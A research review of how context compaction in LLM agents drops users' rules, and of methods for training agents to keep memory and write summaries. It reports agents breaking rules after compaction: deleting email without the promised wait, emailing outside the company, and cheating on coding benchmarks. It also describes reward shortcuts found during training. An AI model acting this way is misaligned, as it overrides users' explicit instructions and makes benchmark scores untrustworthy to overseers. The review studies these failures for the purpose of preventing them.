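With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke rules in 59% of episodes, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Qwen3.6-27B in 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4%. GLM-5.1 broke none. Each model had 27 episodes, so GPT-5.4-mini's 41% is 11 episodes. In a larger run with five of the models, the violation rate rose by an average of 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 43.

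DeepSeek broke rules more often after compaction (16 of 27 episodes) than when it had never received them (10 of 27). Chen attributes this to the summary making the pending request look normal while leaving out the rule against it. With so few episodes, the difference could also be due to chance.

Among the company rules, the increase was largest for a rule that all email must be in English (67 points) and for the ban on external email (62). Among the safety norms, the increase was 14 points for deleting production data and zero for disclosing a social security number or switching off audit logs.

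Violations rose most when the rule was in the user's own messages, among the channels that compaction rewrites. In a test with three models and the five company rules, they rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when a tool had returned it.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, which probably inflates the headline figure of 30%. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The headline figure is much closer to the violation rate at 15 words than at 300. Even the small models in ConPact wrote summaries of roughly 300 to 860 tokens. But Chen's histories are only a few thousand tokens long, and a 300-word summary can cover much less of a history twenty times longer.

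Chen's violation rates, zero for rules that survived and 38% for rules that were dropped, also need careful interpretation. They cover five models and include sessions in which an adversary tried to get the rule dropped. It can also be hard to tell whether a rule has survived in a very short summary. When Chen had three other models judge 81 of the episodes, pairs of them agreed only 62–83% of the time, and one judged every rule to have been dropped. Their majority verdict still gave nearly the same rates, with no violations among 18 surviving rules and 40% among 63 dropped ones.

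Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment supports the same conclusion. The agent deleted email in 28 (37%) of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the instruction to wait, and in 2 (8%) of the 25 whose summary had kept it. But the researchers produced these 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 summaries five times with messages such as "Keep going", so the 25 sessions with the instruction come from only five summaries.

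The contrast between no deletions before compaction and 30 sessions with deletions afterwards is also weaker evidence of compaction's effect than it looks. Before compaction, the agent was still reading through 460 emails, and it might have started deleting later even with its full history. The sessions in which the rule was restated are a better comparison, because they resumed from the same summaries and the same mailbox. Restating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

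Salle and colleagues write in their main text that cheating in ProgramBench starts before the first compaction, but their breakdown by model shows this only for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 had broken a rule before any compaction in 1 of its 11 violating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its 10. In 15 of those 21 runs, the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the relevant rule. However, these two models drop most rules at almost every compaction, so a violation would usually follow such a summary even if the two were unrelated. Cheating could also cause the omission, since an agent that is already cheating may be less likely to include the rule in its summary.

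Ordinary benchmark scores can hide rule-breaking. On ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models, average scores stayed about the same however often an agent compacted its context. When Salle and colleagues scored every rule-breaking run as zero, the average was 0.03 below the task mean in runs without compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. Compaction may not be the cause, because runs with many compactions are also longer and give the agent more time to cheat.

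In the real coding sessions, among process instructions that came up again, agents violated 4 of the 7 that the summary had dropped and 3 of the 19 it had kept. That gap is larger than the one for constraints in general, but 26 cases in one of several categories are weak evidence.

### The summarizer and the acting agent

GLM-5.1's clean record in Chen's main test could come from careful summaries or from careful behavior as an agent. To find out which, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, using three models and the five company rules. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule.

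| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Every agent mostly obeyed the rule when it worked from GLM's summaries. When GLM worked from summaries by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rule in 53% of episodes. GLM's good record therefore comes mainly from its own summaries.

The summarizer affects the violation rate more than the agent does, but a cautious agent makes up for some of what a bad summary leaves out. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent therefore goes a little too far. The average violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarizers and from 29% to 55% across agents. DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of episodes when DeepSeek acted on them but only 33% when Claude did. Each pair of summarizer and agent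 was tested in 15 episodes, so a difference of 20 percentage points is three episodes.

When Chen repeated the test with LangMem, a widely available memory library for agents, GLM broke the rule in 70% of 20 episodes and DeepSeek in 95%. The same model can therefore keep a rule under one summarization set-up and lose it under another, which makes it hard to rank models by how well they preserve constraints. A developer who changes the summarization prompt should test retention again.

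The crossing at least suggests that when an agent breaks a rule after compaction, replacing the summarizer may help more than replacing the agent with a better-behaved model. The summarizer is also the part that reward training changes when the reward reaches the summary tokens.

### Why agents still break a restated rule

Chen's agents obeyed every rule that survived in the summary, but Wang and colleagues' inbox agent deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions even after the researchers had restated the rule. The acting model can't fully explain this difference, because the inbox agent was gpt-oss-120b, which complied 99.7% of the time in the free-response test when the rule came right after the compacted history.

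A likelier reason is that the inbox agent had many more chances to fail. Chen's agents make one decision after compaction, and then the episode ends. The inbox agent kept working until its context reached 100,000 tokens again or the session hit 800 turns, while the restated rule moved further back in its context. If it had 100 opportunities to delete something, a failure rate of 0.14% at each one would produce deletions in 13 of 100 sessions.

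The rules also differ in whether they depend on what the user says next. A ban on emailing anyone outside the company does not, but "Don't act until I tell you to" stops applying once the user gives permission, and an agent can mistake "Keep going" for permission. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so restating the rule would put two conflicting instructions in the context.

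Chen found no violations in 90 episodes, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. When Chen used a keyword search instead of a judge to decide which rules had survived, and included all seven models, agents broke about 1% of the surviving rules. A rate like that would matter over a session with hundreds of decisions.

### Newer models

None of the three main studies tested the strongest models now available as summarizers. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) includes a more recent model, Claude Opus 5, but measures whether agents can finish the task rather than whether constraints survive. It takes successful runs, compacts the history partway through, and has the agent continue. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. Some of the failures might have happened without compaction, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on another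 try. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that newer models have made compaction harmless.

In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing constraints. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol through production harnesses including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, in sessions of 35 to 212 turns. Each session contained ordinary programming work, some facts to remember, and two standing rules that a program checked on every later reply. They also tested seven models in their own harness, where the model decides when to compact and what to keep.

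Every model scored at or near the maximum on the memory questions, much better than the older results might suggest, but those questions asked for facts. Busch and colleagues' example of a standing rule is an instruction to end every reply with a particular reference line. On Gamage's account, habit helps preserve this kind of rule, so a perfect score on it would be little evidence that a model also keeps prohibitions.

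## Training agents to work from a compressed or external memory

Researchers who train agents to work from a short memory have also concentrated on facts. Typically, the agent searches or reads, keeps notes, and earns a reward if its final answer is right. An agent can learn this way to preserve a fact through hundreds of rewrites of its memory. Whether it also learns to preserve a rule depends on which text the harness keeps word for word, which tokens the reward trains, and whether the training tasks included any rules.

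### Rewriting the memory on every turn

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia while keeping only a short running note. The note, which they call the internal state, combines a summary of what the model has found with its reasoning about what to do next.

Suppose a task asks who directed a certain film and when a certain bridge opened. When turn 3 begins, the context contains the prompt with both questions, the internal state from turn 2, the search query the model wrote after it, and the search results. The model writes a new internal state, which might give the director's name and record that the opening date is still missing. It then writes either another query or the final answer. If it writes a query, the harness deletes the old state, query and results, runs the new search, and appends the new results.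 The new state is now the only record of the first two turns. The prompt, including both questions, stays in the context word for word until the end.

The harness also puts the number of remaining turns at the top of each set of results, so the agent doesn't have to remember the limit. Zhou and colleagues added this because an agent that can't see its earlier turns may not know when to finish.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to long documents. The harness splits a document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. For each chunk, the model receives the question, the chunk and its current memory, and writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens, which replaces the old one. After the last chunk, the model answers from the question and the memory alone. Each step fits in a window of about 8,000 tokens, however long the document is, and the model receives the question word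 for word every time.

The question largely determines what the model writes to memory. In one example, the question was where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk mentions a songwriting team based in New York City but not the film, and the model noted the team in case it was relevant. Two chunks later, the model found the director and added her to the memory.

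### Training on a context that keeps changing

A policy gradient method needs the probability that the model assigned to each token, given the text before it. For an ordinary agent, that text is the whole history, and the trainer can compute every probability in one pass over the finished run. In MEM1, the harness has deleted most of the history by the time the model writes its later tokens, so the same pass would give the wrong probabilities.

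Zhou and colleagues still join all the turns into one long sequence, but they add an attention mask that stops each token from drawing on text the harness had deleted before the model wrote that token. A second mask leaves the search results out of the update, so the model is trained only on the internal states, queries and answers it wrote. The reconstruction isn't exact, because each internal state had one position when the model wrote it and another when the model read it a turn later, and the joined sequence contains only one copy. Including a second copy would have slowed training considerably, and they say that leaving it out has no significant effect on the results.

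Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each rewrite as a separate conversation with its own context. Only the last conversation contains an answer to score. Their algorithm, which extends DAPO (a refinement of GRPO), computes an advantage from the final answer and applies it to every token in all the conversations of that attempt. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts at a question succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. A 32,000-token training document is split into seven chunks, so a successful attempt's +0.75 applies to seven versions of the memory as well as to the answer, regardless of what those versions contain.

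MemAgent and MEM1 both use outcome rewards. MemAgent's reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. MEM1 gives one point for each answer that matches exactly, but the whole attempt scores zero if the model gets the output tags wrong or gives the wrong number of answers. Neither reward has a term for what the memory contains or how long it is. The model has to be selective because the harness deletes everything outside the memory and, in MemAgent, also caps the memory's length.

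The training tasks have to require memory, or the model would learn nothing about using it from the reward. Yu and colleagues removed about half of their candidate questions because a 7-billion-parameter model could already answer them without the document. The usual research questions take only about two searches, so Zhou and colleagues trained on tasks that combined two questions and tested on tasks with up to 16.

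MEM1's training run also shows how an agent can raise its reward without doing the task better. Around step 150, the agent began to search less while its reward kept rising. Zhou and colleagues think it had found that fewer searches meant fewer formatting errors. After step 200 it searched more again, and the reward rose faster. More searching brought more right answers, so further training corrected the shortcut. Training would not correct a shortcut that doesn't reduce the number of right answers, such as leaving out a rule that the score doesn't depend on.

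Adding a penalty of −1 for wrong tags helped the model learn the format sooner, but lowered its final score from 0.71 to 0.47 correct answers per two-question task. Its peak context also fell from 640 tokens to 515, although the penalty had nothing to do with memory. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged the model from trying better ways of reasoning.

### Results beyond the training length

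The table compares MEM1 with two untrained models. One has 7 billion parameters, uses MEM1's prompt, and deletes its history in the same way. The other has 14 billion parameters and keeps its full history. Peak tokens are the largest number of tokens in the context at any time, excluding the system prompt.

| Questions per task | MEM1, 7B | Untrained 7B, same method | Untrained 14B, full history |
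|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 correct, 640 peak tokens | 0.26 correct, 828 peak tokens | 0.73 correct, 1,560 peak tokens |
| 8 | 1.87 correct, 801 peak tokens | 0.97 correct, 1,180 peak tokens | 1.55 correct, 4,470 peak tokens |
| 16 | 1.97 correct, 1,040 peak tokens | 0.40 correct, 1,330 peak tokens | 0.57 correct, 3,840 peak tokens |

With 16 questions, MEM1 gave 3.5 times as many correct answers as the larger model, and its peak token use was 27% of the larger model's. But it answered fewer than 2 of the 16 correctly, hardly more than with 8 questions. Its memory may not be the main reason for the low score, because the agent had at most 20 turns, barely more than one search per question. The comparison with the untrained 7B model is also imperfect, since that model had been tuned to follow instructions and MEM1 started from the base version.

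Supervised training on runs by GPT-4o, a stronger model, worked less well than reinforcement learning. The model trained this way averaged 0.43 correct answers on two-question tasks and got none on 16-question tasks.

Yu and colleagues tested MemAgent much further beyond its training length, which was at most 60,000 tokens per document. The 14-billion-parameter version answered 80% of questions correctly at 7,000 tokens, 84% at 56,000 and 71% at 3.5 million, by which point it had rewritten its memory about 700 times. A model of the same size with a million-token window, reading the documents directly, fell from 60% at 7,000 tokens to 38% at 224,000 and 0% at 896,000. Each length had only about 128 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Without reinforcement learning, the same chunk-by-chunk procedure lost a lot of accuracy as documents grew longer.

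Yu and colleagues also tested whether the position of a fact mattered. Accuracy was about 2 points higher on average when all the relevant facts were in the first fifth of the document than when they were scattered at random. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries lost rules from the first message most often. Early text can therefore survive many rewrites, at least when the question tells the model what to look for and the reward depends on finding it, but usually neither condition holds for a rule about how to work.

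The model sometimes lost even relevant facts. In one example, it had to find the headquarters of the company that had employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer. By chunk 60 it had filled its memory with irrelevant notes. At chunk 289 it added a note on Tata Consultancy Services, which has its headquarters in Mumbai, but the note went at the end of a full memory, and the length limit cut it off. The model later condensed its notes, which made room. At chunk 433 it read that Warrier had worked for Tata, but the location was no longer in its memory, and it answered incorrectly. A rule that arrives late in a long run could be lost in the same way.

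### Working from another model's summaries

MEM1 and MemAgent train the model that writes the memory. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A web-search agent keeps its full history until it nears its 32,000-token limit. The harness then sends the history to a separate summarizer, ReSumTool-30B, and restarts the agent with only the summary and the exact original question.

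Wu and colleagues trained ReSumTool-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on more than 9,000 search histories paired with summaries written by the larger model GPT-OSS-120B. ReSumTool-30B learned to reproduce these summaries. They wanted it to extract evidence, identify what was still missing and suggest next steps.

During reinforcement learning, the trainer splits each run wherever the harness inserted a summary. For example, an agent might make four attempts at one question. Attempt 1 fills its context window, continues from a summary and answers correctly. Attempt 2 answers correctly without needing a summary. Attempt 3 needs a summary and answers incorrectly. Attempt 4 runs out of tool calls before it needs a summary, which counts as a failure. Another language model judges the final answers, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages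 are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

| Segment | Input | Text that receives gradient | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1, first part | Question | Reasoning and tool calls | +1 |
| Attempt 1, second part | Question and summary | Reasoning, tool calls and answer | +1 |
| Attempt 2 | Question | Reasoning, tool calls and answer | +1 |
| Attempt 3, first part | Question | Reasoning and tool calls | −1 |
| Attempt 3, second part | Question and summary | Reasoning, tool calls and answer | −1 |
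| Attempt 4 | Question | Reasoning and tool calls | −1 |

Wu and colleagues copy the final advantage to every segment, which they call advantage broadcasting. The early searches in attempt 1 therefore get credit for an answer that came only after the summary. But if attempt 3 failed because the summarizer left out the decisive clue, the searches that found the clue still get −1. The summaries get no gradient because they are only inputs. The trainer averages over the six segments, so an attempt with a summary counts twice as much as one without.

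The agent can still influence the summaries through what it writes. If it restates a clue in its reasoning, the summarizer has more text about that clue, and Wu and colleagues say that broadcasting encourages the agent to collect information that makes for good summaries. An agent could learn to restate a user's rules in the same way, but ReSum's reward encourages this only if breaking them leads to wrong answers.

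Wu and colleagues tested three agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, on three sets of difficult search questions. Each figure in the table below is the average of the nine scores for that set-up. ReSumTool-30B wrote the summaries unless another model is listed.

| Agent's reinforcement learning | Context during the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full history | 18.8% |
| None | Summaries by an ordinary 30B model | 19.4% |
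| None | Summaries | 23.3% |
| With full histories | Full history | 21.0% |
| With full histories | Summaries | 25.4% |
| With summaries | Summaries | 27.7% |

Summaries from ReSumTool-30B raised an untrained agent's average score by 4.5 points, while summaries from the ordinary 30B model that Wu and colleagues built it from added only 0.6. Training the agent on summaries added another 4.4 points. Almost half of that came from reinforcement learning in general, since an agent trained only with full histories also did better with summaries than an untrained one. The scores don't support the further gain of 8.2% that Wu and colleagues attribute to training in their abstract. The trained agent averaged 4.4 points above untrained ReSum and 8.9 points above the untrained agent with its full history.

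Training the summarizer therefore improved scores about as much as training the agent did. The choice of summarizer also had a large effect in Chen's experiments, although Chen measured rule-breaking rather than correct answers. The histories used to train ReSumTool-30B came from search questions, so they would have taught it little about picking out a user's rules.

Wu and colleagues also trained the 30-billion-parameter agent with MEM1's method. It scored slightly higher than ReSum on one of the three benchmarks (19.5% against 18.3%) and lower on the other two, while using nearly three times as many tokens. The same training collapsed for the smaller agents. These agents had already learned to work with a growing history, which may have made it harder to switch to rewriting a note every turn.

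### Editing a store of memories

The agent can also keep its memory outside the context window, where rewriting one entry leaves the others unchanged. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models for long conversations, a memory manager to maintain such a store and a second model to use it. After each turn, a language model picks out information worth remembering. The memory manager receives this information along with related entries from the store. It then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or changes nothing, and writes any new text itself.

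When a question arrives, the harness retrieves the 60 entries most similar to it. The second trained model, the answer agent, picks out the relevant ones and uses them to answer. The answer agent doesn't receive the original conversation.

To train the manager, Yan and colleagues apply its operation to the store, have the answer agent answer a question from the result, and reward the manager when the answer exactly matches the reference. This trains both the manager's choice of operation and the text it writes, while the answer agent's weights stay fixed. They then use the same reward to train the answer agent, both in selecting entries and in answering.

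The paper's examples show why the choice of operation matters. In one conversation, Andrew said he had adopted a dog called Buddy, and later said he had adopted another called Scout. An untrained manager treated the second statement as a contradiction, deleted two entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager updated the first entry to cover both dogs. In another conversation, the store recorded that Joanna was allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur. When she mentioned her allergies to turtles and cockroaches, the untrained manager deleted the broader entry and stored only the new details. The trained manager extended the old entry.

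The second mistake would be dangerous if it involved a constraint. A user might first say "don't email anyone outside the company" and later add "and certainly not the press". A manager that replaced the first instruction with the second would leave the agent free to email a supplier. Memory-R1's training evidently can correct this kind of error, because the training questions are about the stored facts. The two examples are illustrations, however, and don't establish how often it does so.

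Yan and colleagues trained Memory-R1 on only 152 questions and tested it on 1,307, and a judge model scored the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Memory-R1 scored 62.7 when trained by reinforcement learning and 58.8 when trained to imitate GPT-5. Mem0, which chooses among the same four operations by prompting alone, scored 45.7. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Memory-R1 scored 61.5 with reinforcement learning and 61.1 with imitation. Most of the improvement over Mem0 therefore doesn't seem to require reinforcement learning.

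### Keeping notes in files and reading them back

A coding agent can already store text by creating and editing files. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to use ordinary files as their memory. Before the harness replaces the context, the agent writes a note of limited length in CONTINUATION.md, and afterwards it opens the file with an ordinary read command. It can also create other files, which remain exactly as written until the agent changes them.

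Luo and colleagues trained each model on four kinds of task at once: shopping, software repair, web research and building machine-learning models. The gradient reaches every token the model writes, including the contents of its files, and the reward measures only task performance. A judge model scores the answers in web research, and a program checks the results in the other three.

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate from 17.4% to 54.4%. A rival method that trains the agent to write its own summaries reached 48.0% on the same tasks. When Luo and colleagues excluded the memory-writing steps from the update and trained only the rest, the average was 21.1%, so most of the improvement depends on applying the reward to the notes. When the agent could use only CONTINUATION.md throughout training and testing, its success rate was 41.8%, so its other files also helped.

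Luo and colleagues tested whether the agent used its notes by blanking its files the first time the harness replaced the context. The success rate fell by 14.1 percentage points. When they instead substituted notes from a different task, it fell by 11.5 points.

A rule stored in a file can affect what an agent does only if the agent or the harness loads the file before the agent acts. If an agent stored a rule 90% of the time and read it back in 70% of those cases, the rule would be in its context 63% of the time, but a check of the files alone would give 90%.

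Agents often don't read their notes back. Luo and colleagues counted the episodes in which an agent wrote a note beyond the required one, read it later and used it. The share rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. Many tasks may not have needed an extra note, so the remaining 79% aren't all failures, but a rule kept in such a note would have helped only if the agent read and used it, which didn't happen in most episodes. Agents with six dedicated memory tools did much worse, trying to use them in 53 of 261,941 responses and never completing the sequence of writing, reading and using a note.

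In Memory-R1 the harness retrieves memory entries similar to the question, so it can miss a rule that applies to a request but has no words in common with it. A request to send a contract to a lawyer will probably bring up entries about the contract and the lawyer. "Never share documents outside the company" may rank lower, and in a large store it might not be among the 60 entries retrieved. Even if it were, the answer agent could discard it as irrelevant. This second filter raised the judge's score for answers from 60.1 to 62.7, but the questions asked only for facts.

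### The rules in the training tasks

An agent can learn from its reward to keep a user's rule in memory only if some of its training tasks include such a rule. The table lists the instructions that each method's training tasks contain besides the question or goal.

| Method | Training tasks | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MEM1 | Pairs of factual questions; in a separate version, finding a described product in a simulated shop | For the questions, search for one at a time, use the required tags and keep answers short |
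| MemAgent | Questions about documents of up to 60,000 tokens | Give the answer in a set format |
| ReSum | 1,000 difficult web-search questions | Use the required tags, within a limit on tool calls |
| Memory-R1 | 152 questions about long conversations | Choose one of four memory operations |
| Luo and colleagues' file-based method | Shopping, software repair, web research and building machine-learning models | In the shopping tasks, customer requirements that the agent must remember between sessions |

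None of these is a user's prohibition, a request to wait for approval, or an order to stop when a specified event occurs. MEM1's instruction to search for one question at a time is a process constraint, but the agent never had to remember it because the harness kept the prompt word for word. Breaking the instruction also would not have directly lowered the reward.

MEM1, MemAgent and ReSum preserve the user's original question, which the OpenCode set-up of Salle and colleagues loses. If a user wrote "find me a supplier, but don't contact anyone" in one message, and the harness treated the whole message as the question, no rewrite of the memory could remove the instruction not to contact anyone. A rule the user added an hour later would not have this protection. All three methods assume that the user speaks only once, at the start, so they don't train the agent to retain later instructions.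 This could matter if a developer moved the trained model to a harness that summarizes the user's messages along with everything else.

The shopping tasks of Luo and colleagues come closest to testing a constraint. Each task has six sessions, and the harness clears the conversation between them, so the agent must retain the customer's requirements and a record of its own earlier purchases. Training raised the model's success rate from 11.6% to 97.1%, and the rival method, in which the model writes its own summaries, reached 97.5%. Outcome rewards can therefore teach an agent to retain a user's requirements after its context is cleared, when a wrong purchase would lose it the reward. But these requirements determine what the agent should buy, so under the removal test they are mostly part of the goal. An instruction such as "show me the basket before you pay" would be a side constraint, and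 an agent could ignore it and still buy the right products.

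## Training agents to write their own summaries

MEM1 and MemAgent rewrite a short memory at every step. Most coding agents keep their whole history until the context window is nearly full, then summarize it. Several groups now train the model that writes those summaries. They treat the summary as another action in the run and give it the same reward as the other actions, usually for finishing the task.

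### SUPO splits a run at its summaries

*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun et al., 2025) presents a method called SUPO. In one of the paper's tasks, the context window holds 4,000 tokens. When the history reaches 95% of that, the harness removes the latest tool call and its result, then prompts the model to write a summary. The next segment starts with the original prompt, word for word, followed by the summary. This can happen up to seven times in a run, so the agent can work through about 32,000 tokens in total.

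Removing the latest tool call prevents a long result from pushing the summary over the limit, but the model then writes the summary without seeing its last action. This does little harm in a search task, but an agent that had just sent an email would have no record of sending it.

A run with two summaries becomes three training examples:

- The first contains the prompt, the agent's work and the first summary.
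- The second contains the prompt, the first summary, more work and the second summary.
- The third contains the prompt, the second summary, the remaining work and the final answer.

Lu and colleagues prove that the policy gradient for the whole run is the sum of the gradients for these pieces:

gradient = average over runs of [ R × Σ over segments Σ over turns ∇ log π(turn | prompt, previous summary, work so far) ]

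Every segment except the last ends with a summary turn, which the formula treats like any other turn. Because each segment looks like an ordinary short run, existing training software can process it without MEM1's special attention mask.

In practice, SUPO replaces R with a GRPO advantage, which is the same for every token in the run. That advantage depends on whether rewards are averaged over attempts or over segments. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds after two summaries, which split it into three segments, and the other three attempts fail without summarizing. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 if rewards are averaged over the four attempts (1, 0, 0, 0), but only +1 if they are averaged over the six segments (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Averaging over segments thus weakens the signal from long successful runs. SUPO averages over attempts, which gave better results in both of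 the original tests.

The table compares SUPO with ordinary GRPO, which uses a single context window and no summaries. In CodeGym, the agent solves programming puzzles by calling functions one at a time. BrowseComp-Plus has hard search questions over a fixed set of documents. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The SWE-bench Verified results come from *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), a poster for the conference version of the paper.

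| Test | GRPO | SUPO | GRPO tool calls | SUPO tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 44.5% (one 32K window) | 47.7% (up to eight 4K windows) | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 39.0% (one 64K window) | 53.0% (up to three 64K windows) | 6.7 | 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.0% (one 32K window) | 55.0% (up to ten 32K windows) | 27.8 | 74.9 |

The two larger gains come from tests in which SUPO could use several times as much text as GRPO. In CodeGym, where both could use the same total amount, the gain was 3.2 points, or about 4 of the 128 test problems. The results show that agents can learn to do long tasks in a small window, but not how much of the gain comes from better summaries. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose to 60% when SUPO's agent could summarize more often in testing than it had in training.

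### What SUPO's summaries learned to include

Lu and colleagues print summaries from before and after training. One CodeGym puzzle gives the heights of 13 students and asks how many pairs have the shorter student first. The agent has to compare the pairs one by one. Before training, its summary recorded a count of 28 but not which pairs it had compared, so the agent resumed in the wrong place and answered 43 instead of the correct 57. After training, the summary recorded how far the comparisons had got and which pair came next, and the agent answered 57.

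The prompt for this puzzle also includes rules that the agent may not write code to find the answer, may call at most one function per step, and must submit its answer through a function called "done". Neither summary mentions the first two rules. The trained summary includes the instruction to call "done", which the earlier one left out. An agent that never submits an answer can't earn the reward, so the reward should favor summaries that keep this instruction.

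One pair of summaries is too little evidence for a strong conclusion. The harness also resends the whole prompt after each summary, so repeating the ban on code would have been redundant. For the same reason, we can't tell from SUPO's training what would happen to a user's opening rules if only the summary contained them.

### Why a summary differs from other actions

An agent that writes a summary determines what it will know about everything it has done so far, whereas the results of a search are determined by the search engine. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that this makes training unstable. Each update to the weights changes the summaries, and therefore the contexts in which the model takes its later actions. If the summaries get worse, more runs fail, the next update uses poorer data, and performance can collapse.

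They exaggerate when they contrast this with standard reinforcement learning, in which they say observations don't depend on the policy. An agent's choice of searches also determines what it reads next, and SUPO's gradient formula holds with summaries treated as ordinary actions. Summaries differ in practice because a bad one can remove everything the agent had learned, while a bad search adds one useless result.

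Shao and colleagues also argue that summaries get too little training signal. If, for example, 10% of the tokens a model writes belong to summaries, those tokens contribute roughly 10% of the gradient, however much the rest of the run depends on them. When a run fails because information was missing, a single reward for the whole run doesn't distinguish a bad summary from bad decisions made with a good one.

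FoldAct therefore computes separate losses for summaries and actions, and gives summaries their own reward:

- A summary gets +0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded.
- It gets −0.2 if the agent wrote it when there was no information to summarize.

Shao and colleagues call the first part an information retention reward, but its formula doesn't measure what the summary retained. A summary that dropped a user's rule would still get the full +0.2 if the task succeeded. The second part discourages invented content, not omissions.

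FoldAct also has a consistency loss. During training, the harness stores the full history, and the loss penalizes differences between the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens given only the compressed context and those it assigns given the full history. This could matter for constraints, because the full history still contains any rule that a summary dropped. But the loss mainly trains the model to respond similarly to the two contexts, and it can't restore a rule that is missing from the agent's context.

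In two tests of factual questions, the loss raised the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 34.9 to 38.5 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 33.3 to 32.9 on PopQA. FoldAct keeps the original question outside the summary, as SUPO does.

### Learning when to compress

SUPO's harness controls when the agent summarizes. Other methods also train the agent to choose when to summarize, which affects how often a rule is at risk of being lost.

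Under folding, the agent opens a branch for a sub-task and brings back only the result. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) trains the main thread and the branches together with FoldGRPO, a variant of GRPO. FoldGRPO adds a process reward to the advantage of individual tokens. This reward scores how the agent works as well as the final result, and it guides when the agent branches and returns. An instruction that appears inside a branch, such as a warning in a file, reaches the main thread only if the agent includes it in the result.

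*Self-Sum*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), makes summarizing an action that the agent can take at any point. The model first learns from examples of summarizing, and then reinforcement learning adjusts both the timing and the content while discouraging unnecessary summaries. The trained agent summarizes rarely, which gives it fewer chances to lose a rule. But discouraging unnecessary summaries does not reward complete ones, so the agent could still lose a rule the first time it summarizes.

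*ECHO* (2026) replaces the single running summary with memories of individual turns. At each boundary, it keeps the latest three turns and selects memories of up to eight earlier ones, each linked to the turn it came from. It also uses these links to assign credit during training. An old instruction can therefore return to the context without surviving a series of rewrites, if the agent selects the right turn.

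### How CompactionRL rebuilds the context

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents in a set-up closer to production harnesses. It used two models from Z.ai, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion).

Compaction starts when less than 10,240 tokens of the window remain. For GLM-4.5-Air, which had a window of 80,000 tokens, that means at about 70,000. The model summarizes everything except the last two turns, where a turn is one model response and the tool result that follows it. The harness then builds a new context:

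new context = system prompt ⊕ summary ⊕ last two turns

CompactionRL allows up to three compactions per run. Its formula for the history before compaction includes the user's original message as a separate item, but its formula for the history after compaction does not. Taken literally, the formulas mean that a rule in that message survives only if the summary restates it. That would put the user's rules at greater risk than they are in SUPO or FoldAct, and would give CompactionRL's reward more influence over whether they survive.

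The paper's appendices complicate this reading. Each request for a summary includes the original task, so the second summary could restore a rule that the first one lost. The agent is also told to include all user messages and explicit requests from the part being summarized. Li and colleagues list the original prompt at the start of the segment after compaction when they describe the runs they gave to a judge model, so the harness may keep that prompt after all.

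A rule that the user added later wouldn't be in the fresh copy of the task, so it would be lost unless the summaries kept it or it was in the last two turns. The text that introduces the summary also includes an instruction to continue "without asking any further questions", which would conflict with a rule to ask the user before acting.

### How CompactionRL assigns credit

Every segment of a run shares one reward, based on whether the final result is correct. Li and colleagues considered a separate reward for summary quality but decided against it, because hand-designed metrics might not reflect which details help the agent continue. Rewarding only the final result is a reasonable way to train the agent to choose between, say, a file path and an error message. However, it doesn't encourage the agent to keep a rule that it should follow but doesn't need in order to finish the task.

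Summaries affect how many tasks an agent solves as well as how often it breaks rules, so the researchers had reason to train the summarizer. They tried three models as the summarizer, with GLM-4.7-Flash doing the coding. The agent solved 55.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own summaries, and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B.

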